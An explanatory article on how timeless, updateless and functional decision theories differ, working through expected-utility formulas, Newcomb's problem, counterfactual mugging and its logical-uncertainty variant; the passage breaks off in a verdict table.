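# Test problems that separate timeless, functional and updateless decision theories

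## What do timeless, functional and updateless decision theory tell an agent to do?

Timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) all tell an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of the computation it runs. They differ over how the agent should use what it has seen, and over whether it should pick a single act or a whole plan. The three theories developed mostly outside academic philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky created TDT at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Wei Dai set out UDT on the discussion site LessWrong, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote up FDT.

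### Expected utility and the two older theories

The basic rule is the same in all of these theories and in the older ones they compete with: maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so that a one-in-ten chance of 100 dollars is worth 10 to an agent who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the rule as

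$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

Here *a* is an act, each *o* is a possible outcome, and *x* is everything the agent has observed by the time it chooses. The hooked arrow means "if the agent did *a*, this outcome would follow". The rival theories all use this formula but differ in how they calculate the probability inside it.

That disagreement shows up when the agent faces a predictor, a person or machine that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One holds 1,000 dollars in plain view. The other is closed, and the predictor has put a million dollars in it only if she forecast that the agent would take only the closed box. The predictor leaves before the agent chooses.

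Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an act as evidence about the world. After observing *x*, an evidential agent picks the act *a* that maximises E[V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*], where V is the utility of the outcome and E is an expectation. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the box is full, so the agent takes only that box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause and ignores what it is evidence for. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who may pick up either a 1-dollar bill or a 100-dollar bill. If we learn that she took the 1-dollar bill, we should suspect she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays 1,000 dollars for such bills. But if she actually took the 100-dollar bill, we should conclude that taking the 1-dollar bill instead would have left her poorer. CDT uses this second, counterfactual kind of reasoning. In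 the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, the agent applies an operation called *do*, which sets the act to *a*, recomputes whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. The expression to maximise becomes E[V | OBS = *x*, do(ACT = *a*)]. In Newcomb's problem, nothing the agent does can cause the closed box to fill or empty, so a causal agent takes both boxes.

### Choosing the output of a computation

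If two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048, neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on the first can be confident about the second because both run the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays *subjunctively depend* on that function. This relation is broader than causation, since it covers both a scribe who copies down what a calculator shows and two calculators with no common history. It is still narrower than correlation, because if both calculators happen to be pink, changing the colour of one would not change the colour of the other.

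A good predictor is related to the agent roughly as one calculator is to the other. To forecast the choice, the predictor has to work out what the agent's decision procedure returns, either by simulating it or by reasoning about it. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) adds a node for this abstract computation to the causal diagram, with arrows to both the agent at the boxes and the predictor's simulation. The simulation need not be exact. One node is still enough if the predictor runs a different program that must return the same answer. If the answers will only probably match, an extra variable can represent the uncertainty.

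Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) reaches much the same idea from programming. The agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y rather than Z, every program that calls S on X receives Y, and so does every program that calls a different routine S′ that provably gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical world as another program with S somewhere inside it. The agent should return whichever output makes the programs it cares about run the way it most prefers.

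In each version the agent compares its options by supposing that its own computation gives one output or another. But a fixed procedure on a fixed input has only one output. If that output is "take the closed box", then the supposition that it is "take both" is false in the same way that 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is false. A *logical counterfactual* is the supposition that a fixed computation gives a different output and that everything that depends on the output changes to match. Yudkowsky accepts that a timeless agent imagines impossible worlds whenever it deliberates, but replies that the agent does not yet know which of them are impossible. A causal agent in Newcomb's problem, he argues, imagines worlds that it could already know to be impossible, in which it and a perfect simulation of it choose differently.

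There is no accepted account of how to reason with logical counterfactuals. Abram Demski, who has written widely on these theories, calls them "wide open" in a comment on Issa Rice's *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019). Wei Dai's first version of UDT assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the beliefs the agent needs, which he presents as a stand-in for an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this gap is the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but they regard it as a technical difficulty for two reasons. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs answers only to narrow questions about who is predicting it.

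In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, objects to having the agent suppose that FDT gives an output it doesn't give. He points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If the supposition works like that, then had FDT recommended both boxes, the closed box would have been both empty and full. The agent's revised beliefs would also violate the laws of probability, since the agent would stay certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they entail. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes a different output for one problem may hold fixed what it would do in another. The theory needs an answer, and the choice between acts and policies, discussed below, partly depends on the same question. Schwarz would prefer the agent to suppose something that could be true, such as "I am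 the kind of agent who chooses this".

We can still work out a theory's verdicts, meaning the acts it prescribes in given problems, because the description of a test problem supplies the dependencies. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) notes that the description of a philosophical dilemma implicitly supplies its causal structure. The same holds for logical structure. If the story says that the predictor's forecast matches the output of the agent's computation, then supposing a different output means supposing a different forecast, and the calculation can proceed. A verdict is therefore only as firm as the reading of the story behind it. If the story leaves unclear what depends on what, the formulas below do not settle the matter.

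### The formulas

Write true(φ) for the supposition that a statement φ about a computation holds, with everything that depends on φ changed to match. Yudkowsky and Soares use this operator and admit that nobody has a clear definition of it. With it, the first of the theories reads

$$\mathrm{TDT}(x) = \underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; E\,[\,V \mid \mathrm{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{true}(\mathrm{TDT}(x)=a)\,]$$

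where "argmax" means "the *a* that makes the following quantity largest". The observation *x* occurs in two places on the right-hand side. Inside the brackets of TDT(*x*) it only identifies the question, namely what this procedure should return on this input. In "OBS = *x*" it serves as evidence: the agent throws out every world in which it would have seen something else, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Yudkowsky's own paper describes the procedure in words and defers the formal algorithm, because he wanted to add further steps first. The formula comes from a 2014 paper by Daniel Hintze, by way of riceissa, who put it into the notation of the FDT paper.

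Wei Dai's theory of 2009, now known as UDT1.0, keeps the first use of the observation and gives up the second:

$$\mathrm{UDT1.0}(x) = \underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; E\,[\,V \mid \mathrm{true}(\mathrm{UDT1.0}(x)=a)\,]$$

In his original notation the agent sums over the possible execution histories of all the programs it cares about, and never sets the probability of any program to zero on the strength of its input. The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares printed in 2017 has the same shape, with Pearl's *do* in place of the undefined operator:

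$$\mathrm{FDT}(x) = \underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; E\,[\,V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(x)=a)\,]$$

Their full version also lists as inputs the agent's probabilities and a graph of what depends on what, which the agent must have before it starts. They state that when the agent sees *y* but might have seen *x*, a CDT agent changes what it conditions on, whereas an FDT agent changes which node of the graph it intervenes on.

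Finally there is Wei Dai's revision of 2010, UDT1.1. A *policy* is a complete plan that assigns an act to every possible observation. With two possible observations and two acts there are four policies, and UDT1.1 ranks these four and not the two acts:

$$\mathrm{UDT1.1}(x) = \pi^*(x), \quad \text{where}\;\; \pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; E\,[\,V \mid \mathrm{true}(\mathrm{UDT1.1}=\pi)\,]$$

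The agent finds the best plan, which lists an action for each possible observation, and then takes the action listed for what it has seen. Wei Dai had the agent choose a whole plan because agents who follow UDT1.0 can fail to coordinate when they see different things. The search for the best plan does not use the agent's actual observation. Rice's post originally included the observation in the search, but years later, after a reader questioned the notation, he concluded that the search probably doesn't need it.

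Two features of a formula are enough to classify it. The first is whether "OBS = *x*" appears after the conditioning bar. An *updateful* theory includes it, because it evaluates options with beliefs conditioned on the observation. An *updateless* theory leaves it out and uses the beliefs held before the observation. The second feature is the symbol beneath "argmax", which is *a* if the theory selects acts and π if it selects policies.

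### What updating changes

An updateless agent does not ignore what it sees. Its output on one input can differ from its output on another, and in everyday cases it behaves just as a textbook Bayesian would. Wei Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent watches the balls come out one at a time and has to state the probability that the next one will be red, for a logarithmic score. He gives the best answer as the share of red among the balls that remain, and the working is short. Suppose that the agent has seen one ball, a red one. In half of all the worlds in its prior the first ball is red, and in those the next is red with probability 4/9. Its answer *q* to the history "one red" therefore contributes

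$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{4}{9}\log q + \tfrac{5}{9}\log(1-q)\right]$$

to its expected score, and contributes nothing in worlds where the first ball is white, since the agent never faces that history there. The expression is largest at *q* = 4/9. An updateful agent would drop the factor of one half and find the same maximum.

The example generalises. Let the subscript *a* mark probabilities and expectations under the supposition that the agent's computation returns *a* on input *x*. The quantity that an updateless agent maximises then splits in two:

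$$P_a(x)\,E_a[V \mid x] \;+\; P_a(\text{not } x)\,E_a[V \mid \text{not } x]$$

An updateful agent considers only the expectation in the first term. If the choice of *a* changes neither the chance of seeing *x* nor what happens when the agent does not see *x*, the remaining quantities are constants, and updateful and updateless agents choose alike. They can disagree only if *a* affects at least one of these, and a predictor can make it affect either. She may reward or punish the agent in one situation for what it would do in another, or she may use her forecast to determine which situation the agent ends up in.

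If her forecast does decide that, the TDT formula has a further gap. The agent conditions on its observation and supposes an output, but the formula doesn't specify what happens to the observation when the supposed output would have prevented it. The agent might treat the observation as fixed, or it might let the supposition change it. The updateless formulas avoid the question because they never condition on the observation.

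The usual reason for adopting an updateless theory is consistency over time. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it makes on the spot. According to LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), a UDT agent is supposed to act as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. Formally, it evaluates its options using the beliefs it would have held when making those commitments.

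### The grid

The two features together give four cells.

| | Act selection | Policy selection |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | TDT; updateful FDT over acts | No standard name; updateful FDT over policies belongs here |
| Updateless | UDT1.0; FDT as printed in 2017 | UDT1.1; FDT over policies, without conditioning |

CDT and EDT would both belong in the top left cell with TDT, since they also condition on the observation and choose acts. They differ from TDT in the kind of conditional they use to evaluate those acts.

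The top right cell is nearly empty in the literature. Riceissa's table covers nine theories and includes no updateful theory that chooses policies. It is easy enough to write one down, though:

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; E\,[\,V \mid \mathrm{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{true}(D=\pi)\,]$$

D is the agent's decision procedure, and the agent then does π\*(*x*). It ranks complete plans, but counts only their results in worlds where it has seen *x*. A plan's entries for other observations can still affect those results, because such a world may contain a second copy of the agent who has seen something else, or a predictor whose behaviour depends on what the agent would have done on seeing something else. Where those entries don't affect the results, the rule picks the same act as TDT, provided that both handle the observation in the same way.

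### Two readings of functional decision theory

The 2017 paper is the reason some version of FDT appears in each of the four cells. Read literally, its printed formula is updateless and selects acts. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares add that they prefer a version in which the agent ranks policies, and that the difference matters in certain problems with several agents but not in any problem they discuss. Riceissa takes the formula and the footnote at face value and lists two theories, pairing FDT over acts with UDT1.0 and FDT over policies with UDT1.1. He knew of no problem on which FDT over acts and UDT1.0 give different answers.

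The second reading is in the LessWrong wiki. LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2025), which Demski last edited, describes the FDT paper as a general framework that "remains agnostic" between an updateless approach like UDT and an updateful one like TDT. On this view FDT is a name for the shared idea of choosing the output of one's decision procedure, and whoever applies it must still decide whether to update. *Updateful FDT* is what results if the answer is yes. The agent conditions on the observation before comparing outputs:

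$$\underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; E\,[\,V \mid \mathrm{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(x)=a)\,]$$

The same change to the policy version gives updateful FDT over policies. On paper, the act version looks like TDT under another name.

There is some support for the neutral reading. Rob Bensinger, whom riceissa quotes, wrote that accepting FDT does not necessarily commit anyone to the philosophical ideas associated with updatelessness. The 2017 paper, in general remarks on all the theories it compares, allows that an agent's model of the world might be a probability distribution already updated on her observations. An agent who uses such a distribution in the printed formula has updated before applying it. But the paper explicitly contrasts conditioning on an observation with changing the node of intervention, which is hard to reconcile with an agent who does both. The wiki article itself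 credits FDT with backing away from TDT's updatefulness, which it calls a fundamental mistake. The printed formula, then, is updateless. The neutral reading is better evidence of what the name was supposed to cover than of what the formula does. Later writers use the name both ways, so a claim about what "FDT" recommends needs to specify the version.

### Conditioning or intervening

UDT and FDT also differ in how the agent supposes an output, which the grid doesn't show. An FDT agent intervenes on a graph, much as a CDT agent does with its physical act. Wei Dai wanted something closer to EDT. His agent assigns probabilities to logical facts it has not yet worked out, including statements of the form "source code X outputs Y", and conditions on such a statement as it would on any other evidence. The agent has to be uncertain about logic, because otherwise every output but one would have probability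 zero and it could not condition on the others.

In the comments on riceissa's post, Wei Dai said that conditioning is simpler and more elegant, and that he knew of no compelling argument for the graphs. He granted that the evidential version also has unresolved problems. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that uses conditioning in a footnote, but set it aside because they lacked a definition of conditional probability that works with false logical sentences. The two methods can give different expected utilities if the agent's output is evidence for something that does not depend on it. If the problem description rules that out and states exactly what does depend on the output, the methods give the same expected utilities, and true(φ) in the formulas above can stand for either.

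### Order of publication

The updateless theory was published before the full account of TDT, the updateful theory it set out to improve on. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which had already developed related ideas, to May 2006. Wei Dai published his post on 13 August 2009, before Yudkowsky had published TDT in any detail, and explained that he was tired of waiting for it. The post does not use the word "updateless", which came later. UDT1.1 followed in February 2010, and Yudkowsky's paper on TDT is dated the same year.

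FDT appeared in October 2017. According to the wiki, Yudkowsky and Soares hoped the term would cover both TDT and UDT, and they invited Wei Dai to be a co-author. He declined because the paper came to rely on the intuitions of causal decision theory. Some writers use "logical decision theory" for the whole family, meaning any theory that uses logical counterfactuals, regardless of whether the agent updates or what it chooses between.

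## Who pays in counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is the simplest problem in which updateful and updateless theories lead to different choices. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes Omega, a completely honest predictor who can foresee what the agent would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, she gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money. An agent that follows an updateless theory pays, while one that follows an updateful theory refuses.

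Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, and its choice will affect nothing else in the world. It had no warning, so it could not sign a contract beforehand that made refusing more expensive than paying. He also assumes that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so the agent can't suppose a copy of it elsewhere is collecting the prize.

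The problem is older than the name "counterfactual mugging". According to a commenter on the post, in 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described work by Korff that contained the same problem. Daniel Hintze's 2014 paper, the source of the TDT formula above, includes it under the name "Curious Benefactor", with different sums.

Another commenter offered an everyday version. A company is selling 100-dollar lottery tickets for a prize of 10,000 dollars, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Some readers thought you owed Bob 100 dollars, but others pointed out that you will go on living near him and may want such favours again. The story also leaves out a condition that counterfactual mugging needs, which is that Bob would have kept the winnings if you were the sort of person who wouldn't repay him. Without that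 condition, the agent's willingness to pay on tails would earn nothing on heads.

### The value of paying, before and after the toss

Suppose that the agent values every dollar equally. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −100 dollars and refusing is still worth nothing.

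UDT1.0 and FDT as published in 2017 use the first pair of figures, so they pay. UDT1.1 ranks whole plans, but it gets the same figures and also pays, because the agent has a choice to make only on tails. TDT, updateful FDT, CDT and EDT condition on tails and use the second pair, so they refuse. Updateful FDT over policies also refuses, because every plan that includes paying loses 100 dollars in the worlds where the coin landed tails.

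An agent that would pay on tails receives 10,000 dollars on heads, and one that would refuse receives nothing. The theories disagree about paying because an updateful agent leaves this difference out of its calculation. The chance of the observation doesn't cause the disagreement, since tails has a probability of one half whatever the agent does.

Both kinds of agent agree on all the facts, including that the coin landed tails and that a refuser would have gone without the 10,000 dollars on heads. One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had explained that it was withholding the money because it had found that the agent would have refused to pay. Anyone who heard this would wish to have been the sort of person who pays. A second commenter replied that the two results are no longer equally likely, since the toss is over and the agent has lost it.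 The first argument uses the probabilities from before the toss, while the second uses those from after it. Nesov ends by asking whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning.

### How accurate must the predictor be?

Omega doesn't need to be anywhere near perfect for an updateless agent to pay. Let *p* be the probability that her forecast is right, and suppose that she is as likely to mistake a payer for a refuser as the other way round. Then the two dispositions are worth

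$$\text{pay: } -\tfrac{1}{2}(100) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(10{,}000) \qquad\quad \text{refuse: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(10{,}000)$$

Paying has the higher expected value when 10,000(2*p* − 1) is greater than 100, which means that *p* must exceed 0.505. If the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time, paying is worth 2,950 dollars and refusing is worth 2,000. If her errors are not symmetric, the probability that she forecasts payment must be higher when the agent would pay than when it would refuse. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai requires only that this difference be "sufficiently large"; with these sums, it must be more than one percentage point. Her accuracy doesn't matter to an updateful agent, for whom paying after tails is worth −100 dollars even when *p* is 1.

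For a payment *L* and a prize *G*, the threshold is ½ + *L*/(2*G*), so raising both in proportion leaves it unchanged. Commenters on the original post tested this with an Omega who asks for fifteen murders and might have revealed how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had fallen the other way. One said he would commit the murders. Another replied that an agent who hears such a request should think it more likely that it has gone mad than that Omega is real. That reply changes the probabilities used in the formula but not the formula itself.

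Whether an updateless agent pays also depends on the coin's odds. With a perfect predictor and a probability *h* of heads, paying is worth 10,000*h* − 100(1 − *h*), which is positive only if *h* is greater than 1/101. An updateless agent who knew beforehand that *h* was lower than this would therefore refuse. In the comments on his post *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski similarly says that some counterfactual muggings are just bad deals, and gives the example of paying 10 dollars for the sake of a million in a world that was incredibly unlikely from the start.

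An updateless agent also has to consider predictors it hasn't met. Caspian, another commenter on Nesov's post, invented "No-mega", who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability *q*, and otherwise contains Omega with her coin. Being disposed to pay Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − *q*) dollars, and being disposed to refuse her is worth 10,000*q*. An updateless agent pays only if *q* is below about 0.33, and it keeps using that *q* even after it sees Omega come out of the box. The usual verdict that an updateless agent pays therefore depends on predictors who reward refusal being absent or rare enough. An updateful agent who meets Omega can ignore No-mega, but it refuses to pay anyway.

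### Wei Dai's program

Counterfactual mugging is the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where Wei Dai writes out the whole problem as a short program. He makes heads the losing side. The version below swaps his labels so that tails loses, as in the original problem, and simplifies the wording:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and S("tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
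    if coin == "heads" and predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

S is the agent's decision procedure. On tails, the program runs S to determine whether the agent pays. On heads, it instead calls the predictor's routine, which works out what S would return given the input "tails". The value of S("tails") therefore affects both runs of the program.

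The agent starts with 100 dollars. If S("tails") is "pay" and the predictor is perfect, the agent ends up with nothing on tails and 10,100 dollars on heads, an average of 5,050. If S("tails") is "refuse", it ends up with 100 dollars either way. The difference is 4,950 dollars, as before.

Wei Dai's algorithm does not set the probability of the heads run to zero when it receives the input "tails". It may ignore a program only if that program neither calls S on the present input nor depends logically on what S returns. The heads run never calls S on "tails", but it does depend logically on the result, because the predictor's routine gives a different answer if S("tails") is different. The heads run therefore keeps its original weight of one half, and the agent pays.

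With a small change to the program, the same algorithm can behave like an updateful one. If Omega gives away the 10,000 dollars on heads without predicting anything, the heads run has no connection with S and adds the same amount to both options. Paying then gives an average of 5,050 dollars and refusing gives 5,100, so the agent refuses.

In a comment on his later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai recalls that UDT at first appeared to solve several problems at once, including counterfactual mugging, Newcomb's problem, cooperation with a psychological twin, and the problems in anthropic reasoning that had led him to it. He adds that nobody knew then that its open problems would remain open for so long.

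### Why a timeless agent refuses

A TDT agent refuses to pay even though TDT represents the connection between the agent's choice and Omega's prediction, just as it does in Newcomb's problem. When the agent supposes that its output on tails is "pay", it also supposes that Omega predicted payment.

The prediction affects the agent's money only if the coin lands heads. The agent has already conditioned on tails, and its causal diagram has no arrow from its computation to the coin, so no supposition about its output can make heads possible again. Supposing that it pays changes the prediction, but after tails the prediction doesn't affect its money, so paying only loses it 100 dollars. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines the contents of a box the agent is about to open, so the same kind of supposition makes a difference of a million dollars.

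The TDT formula does not specify how to treat observations that a supposed output would have prevented. This gap does not matter in counterfactual mugging, because the coin lands tails whether the agent pays or refuses. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that he had no general theory under which an agent pays in counterfactual mugging.

Whether an agent pays depends on whether it updates on what it observes, and a theory can reject this updating without adopting logical counterfactuals. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a "policy-based" version of causal decision theory. Barnett thinks CDT is right about what depends on what, and rejects FDT's account. But the policy-based theory declines to condition on some of the agent's observations, and the chapter defending this feature opens with the Curious Benefactor.

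A timeless agent would pay if the problem were slightly different, which is why the restrictions at the start matter. Suppose the coin were quantum, both results occurred in branches of equal weight, and the agent cared equally about its copies in each. Updating on tails would no longer rule out the heads branch, because the agent would still believe that a copy of it was there. Its output would determine what that copy received, so paying would again be worth 4,950 dollars on average. An agent that suspects it might be Omega's simulation has a related reason to pay.

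Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose the agent expects one more round with a new toss, and the same computation determines its answer to Omega in both rounds. Paying then costs 100 dollars now and has an expected value of 4,950 dollars in the next round, so a timeless agent pays. But if the agent treats "tails in round one" and "tails in round two" as separate inputs with independent outputs, paying now does nothing for the later round, so the agent refuses in both.

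### When each side of the coin pays for the other

In the original problem, an agent who sees tails and refuses is 100 dollars richer than one who pays. Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently came up with a variant in which refusing leaves the agent poorer however the coin falls. Leong, in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, restates this variant before improving on it. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks for 100 dollars in either case. She then gives the agent 10,000 dollars if she predicts that it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. There are four possible policies:

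| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average for a fair coin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay on both | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse on both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is named after the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the players are the agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails. Each saves 100 dollars by refusing to pay, whatever the other would do, but if both refuse, neither receives the 10,000 dollars.

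UDT1.1 picks the first policy in the table. UDT1.0 considers one observation at a time and reaches the same result. Paying on heads costs 100 dollars in half of the worlds and earns 10,000 dollars in the other half, regardless of its answer on tails, so it pays. It pays on tails for the same reason.

Whether a TDT agent pays depends on how it understands its own computation, and in particular on a question Schwarz asked: when the agent supposes a different output for one problem, may it hold fixed what it would do in another? Suppose first that it may. After seeing heads, the agent treats its answer on tails, and therefore Omega's forecast, as settled. Paying can then only lose it 100 dollars, so it refuses. It would have refused on tails for the same reason, so it ends up with nothing.

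Choosing between policies doesn't help an updateful agent on this assumption. After heads, it ranks the policies by the second column of the table, finds that paying only on tails is best, and so refuses to pay. After tails, it would rank them by the third column, prefer paying only on heads, and also refuse. In each case, its preferred policy relies on the agent paying after the other result, which it wouldn't do.

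Suppose instead that the agent regards the two requests as the same question, because nothing about heads or tails gives it a reason to answer them differently. Then it pays after both results or after neither, so only the first and last policies remain possible, and after either result it compares 9,900 dollars with nothing. TDT now pays, just as it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. It doesn't need to give any weight to the result that didn't happen, since the 9,900 dollars are in the branch it is in.

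This second reading weakens the variant as an argument for paying in the original problem. An agent can pay here for its own benefit, whereas an agent who sees tails in the original gains nothing by paying. A defender of the variant could make the two requests less alike, for instance by having Omega ask for 200 dollars on tails. Always paying would then leave the agent with 9,900 dollars on heads and 9,800 on tails, still far better than always refusing. The agent would have less reason to think its two answers must be the same, and if it followed a theory that updates, it might refuse both times.

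### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski sorts problems by who benefits from updateless reasoning. In an *all-upside* case, the agent does better in the situation it is in. In a *mixed-upside* case, the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in when it chooses. His example of a mixed-upside case is counterfactual mugging. He calls the claim that paying has the higher expected value there "quite subjective", because it depends entirely on the agent's prior.

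In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, always paying beats always refusing by $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so paying is better whatever the coin's odds. In counterfactual mugging, paying does $10,000 better than refusing on heads but $100 worse on tails, so the agent has to weigh the gain against the loss using the probability of each.

The prior still matters in the prisoner's dilemma, however, if the agent can answer differently on heads and tails. Suppose that the coin lands heads 99.5 per cent of the time. Always paying is worth 9,900 dollars, but paying only on tails is worth 0.995 × 10,000 − 0.005 × 100, or 9,949.50 dollars. An updateless agent would therefore pay only on tails, and would lose 100 dollars on the rare occasions when the coin landed tails. Always paying beats always refusing whichever way the coin lands, so the prior is irrelevant only if the agent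 must give the same answer on both sides.

A commenter objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. The commenter saw a different distinction: the agent in counterfactual mugging exists whatever it chooses, while in some all-upside cases the agent's choice can rule out the situation it is in. Demski agreed and restated his distinction in terms of commitments. Committing in an all-upside case replaces some possible worlds with definitely better ones, while committing in a mixed-upside case is a gamble.

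Demski thinks that a theory can handle all-upside cases without handling mixed-upside ones, but that the reverse is unlikely. For example, a timeless agent that treats its answers on heads and tails as the same pays in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma but refuses in counterfactual mugging. Updateless policy selection handles both kinds of case with a single rule, but Demski suggests that two separate mechanisms might be better. The all-upside cases might allow guarantees that hold whatever the prior, while the mixed-upside ones call for compromise, especially when the coin flip is replaced by an arithmetic fact that the agent could work out for itself.

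## Does the answer change when the coin is a fact of arithmetic?

If Omega uses a mathematical fact in place of a coin, two agents that both follow an updateless theory can give different answers. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) keeps the dollar amounts from the original problem but makes them depend on whether the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even or odd. Omega announces that she has found the digit to be 8, which is even, so she asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid in the even case. Some later writers call the problem "counterlogical mugging".

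The digit is even and, unlike the result of a coin toss, could not have been otherwise. An agent that hasn't worked it out may still think odd and even equally likely. This is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about something that already follows from what the agent knows. Nesov suggests treating the digit's position as random. The 10,001st digit is 5, so if Omega could just as easily have asked about that one, her choice of position replaces the coin toss.

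The problem also requires that Omega didn't pick the digit because she knew it was even. A commenter pointed out that she could otherwise extract money from payers whenever she liked. Nesov replied that her decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit.

### What Omega has to predict

When the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Running the agent's program may not be enough. Nesov considers a program that computes the digit and pays only if it is odd. The 10,001st digit is odd, so an ordinary run ends in payment, and a naive predictor would hand over the prize. On an even digit the same program refuses to pay the 100 dollars, so it would collect the prize without ever paying when asked.

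Nesov's Omega prevents this with what he calls surgery. She finds the step where the program checks whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "false", and runs the altered program. It refuses to pay, so she withholds the prize. To earn the prize, an agent must be willing to pay when its own calculation shows that the digit is even.

One commenter objected that a program's source code doesn't determine what it would do if the 10,001st digit were even, so the answer depends on how Omega edits the program. Omega could instead ask what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, which has a definite answer. But an agent that can check the claim would then win either way. It would refuse to pay if the claim was true and pay if it was false, since an honest Omega makes false claims only in her simulations.

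Nesov defends the surgery by arguing that everything the agent knows about a distant digit comes from one procedure, which Omega can locate. The fact that 1 is odd affects far more of the agent's thinking and would be much harder to change. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Abram Demski likewise expects an agent in the "even" hypothetical to eventually discover that the digit is even, and an agent in the "odd" one to discover that it is odd.

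Surgery may also give the agent a reason to pay that doesn't involve impossible worlds. Another commenter noted that an agent whose calculation comes out even can't tell whether the digit really is even or Omega has altered its code. It should therefore act as if it didn't know. This reason doesn't apply to the verdicts below, which assume the agent is certain it is not the altered copy.

### Three agents and their verdicts

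Being updateless about observations doesn't settle whether to pay, because an agent with enough computing power can derive the digit from the definition of pi without observing anything. Its prior then gives "odd" a probability of zero, and leaving "OBS = *x*" out of the formula doesn't change that. The formulas don't specify how much mathematics the prior should contain. In Wei Dai's first version, the decision may depend on how long the "mathematical intuition subroutine" runs.

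Let *p* be the probability of an odd digit under the beliefs the agent uses to compare its options. If Omega predicts perfectly, the agent pays when *p* is greater than 1/101, the same threshold as for a biased coin. The following three agents differ only in the *p* they use.

An updateful agent that has learned the digit sets *p* to zero, whether it learned the digit from Omega or by calculation. Paying is then worth −$100, so the agent refuses. Agents that follow TDT, CDT, EDT or either kind of updateful FDT all refuse in this case.

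Suppose next that the agent is updateless about observations but uses everything it can prove. If the digit is too hard for it to compute, it learns the digit only from Omega's announcement, which is an observation, so it doesn't condition on it. Its *p* stays at one half, and it pays because the expected gain is 4,950 dollars. If it can compute the digit, it proves that *p* is zero before Omega speaks, and it refuses.

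The third agent compares its options from a state of mathematical ignorance fixed in advance, in which *p* is one half. Even if it knows that the digit is 8, it doesn't use this fact to decide whether to pay, so it pays. An agent that treats its own calculations in this way is *logically updateless*.

| Agent | Digit too hard to compute | Digit it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Refuses | Refuses |
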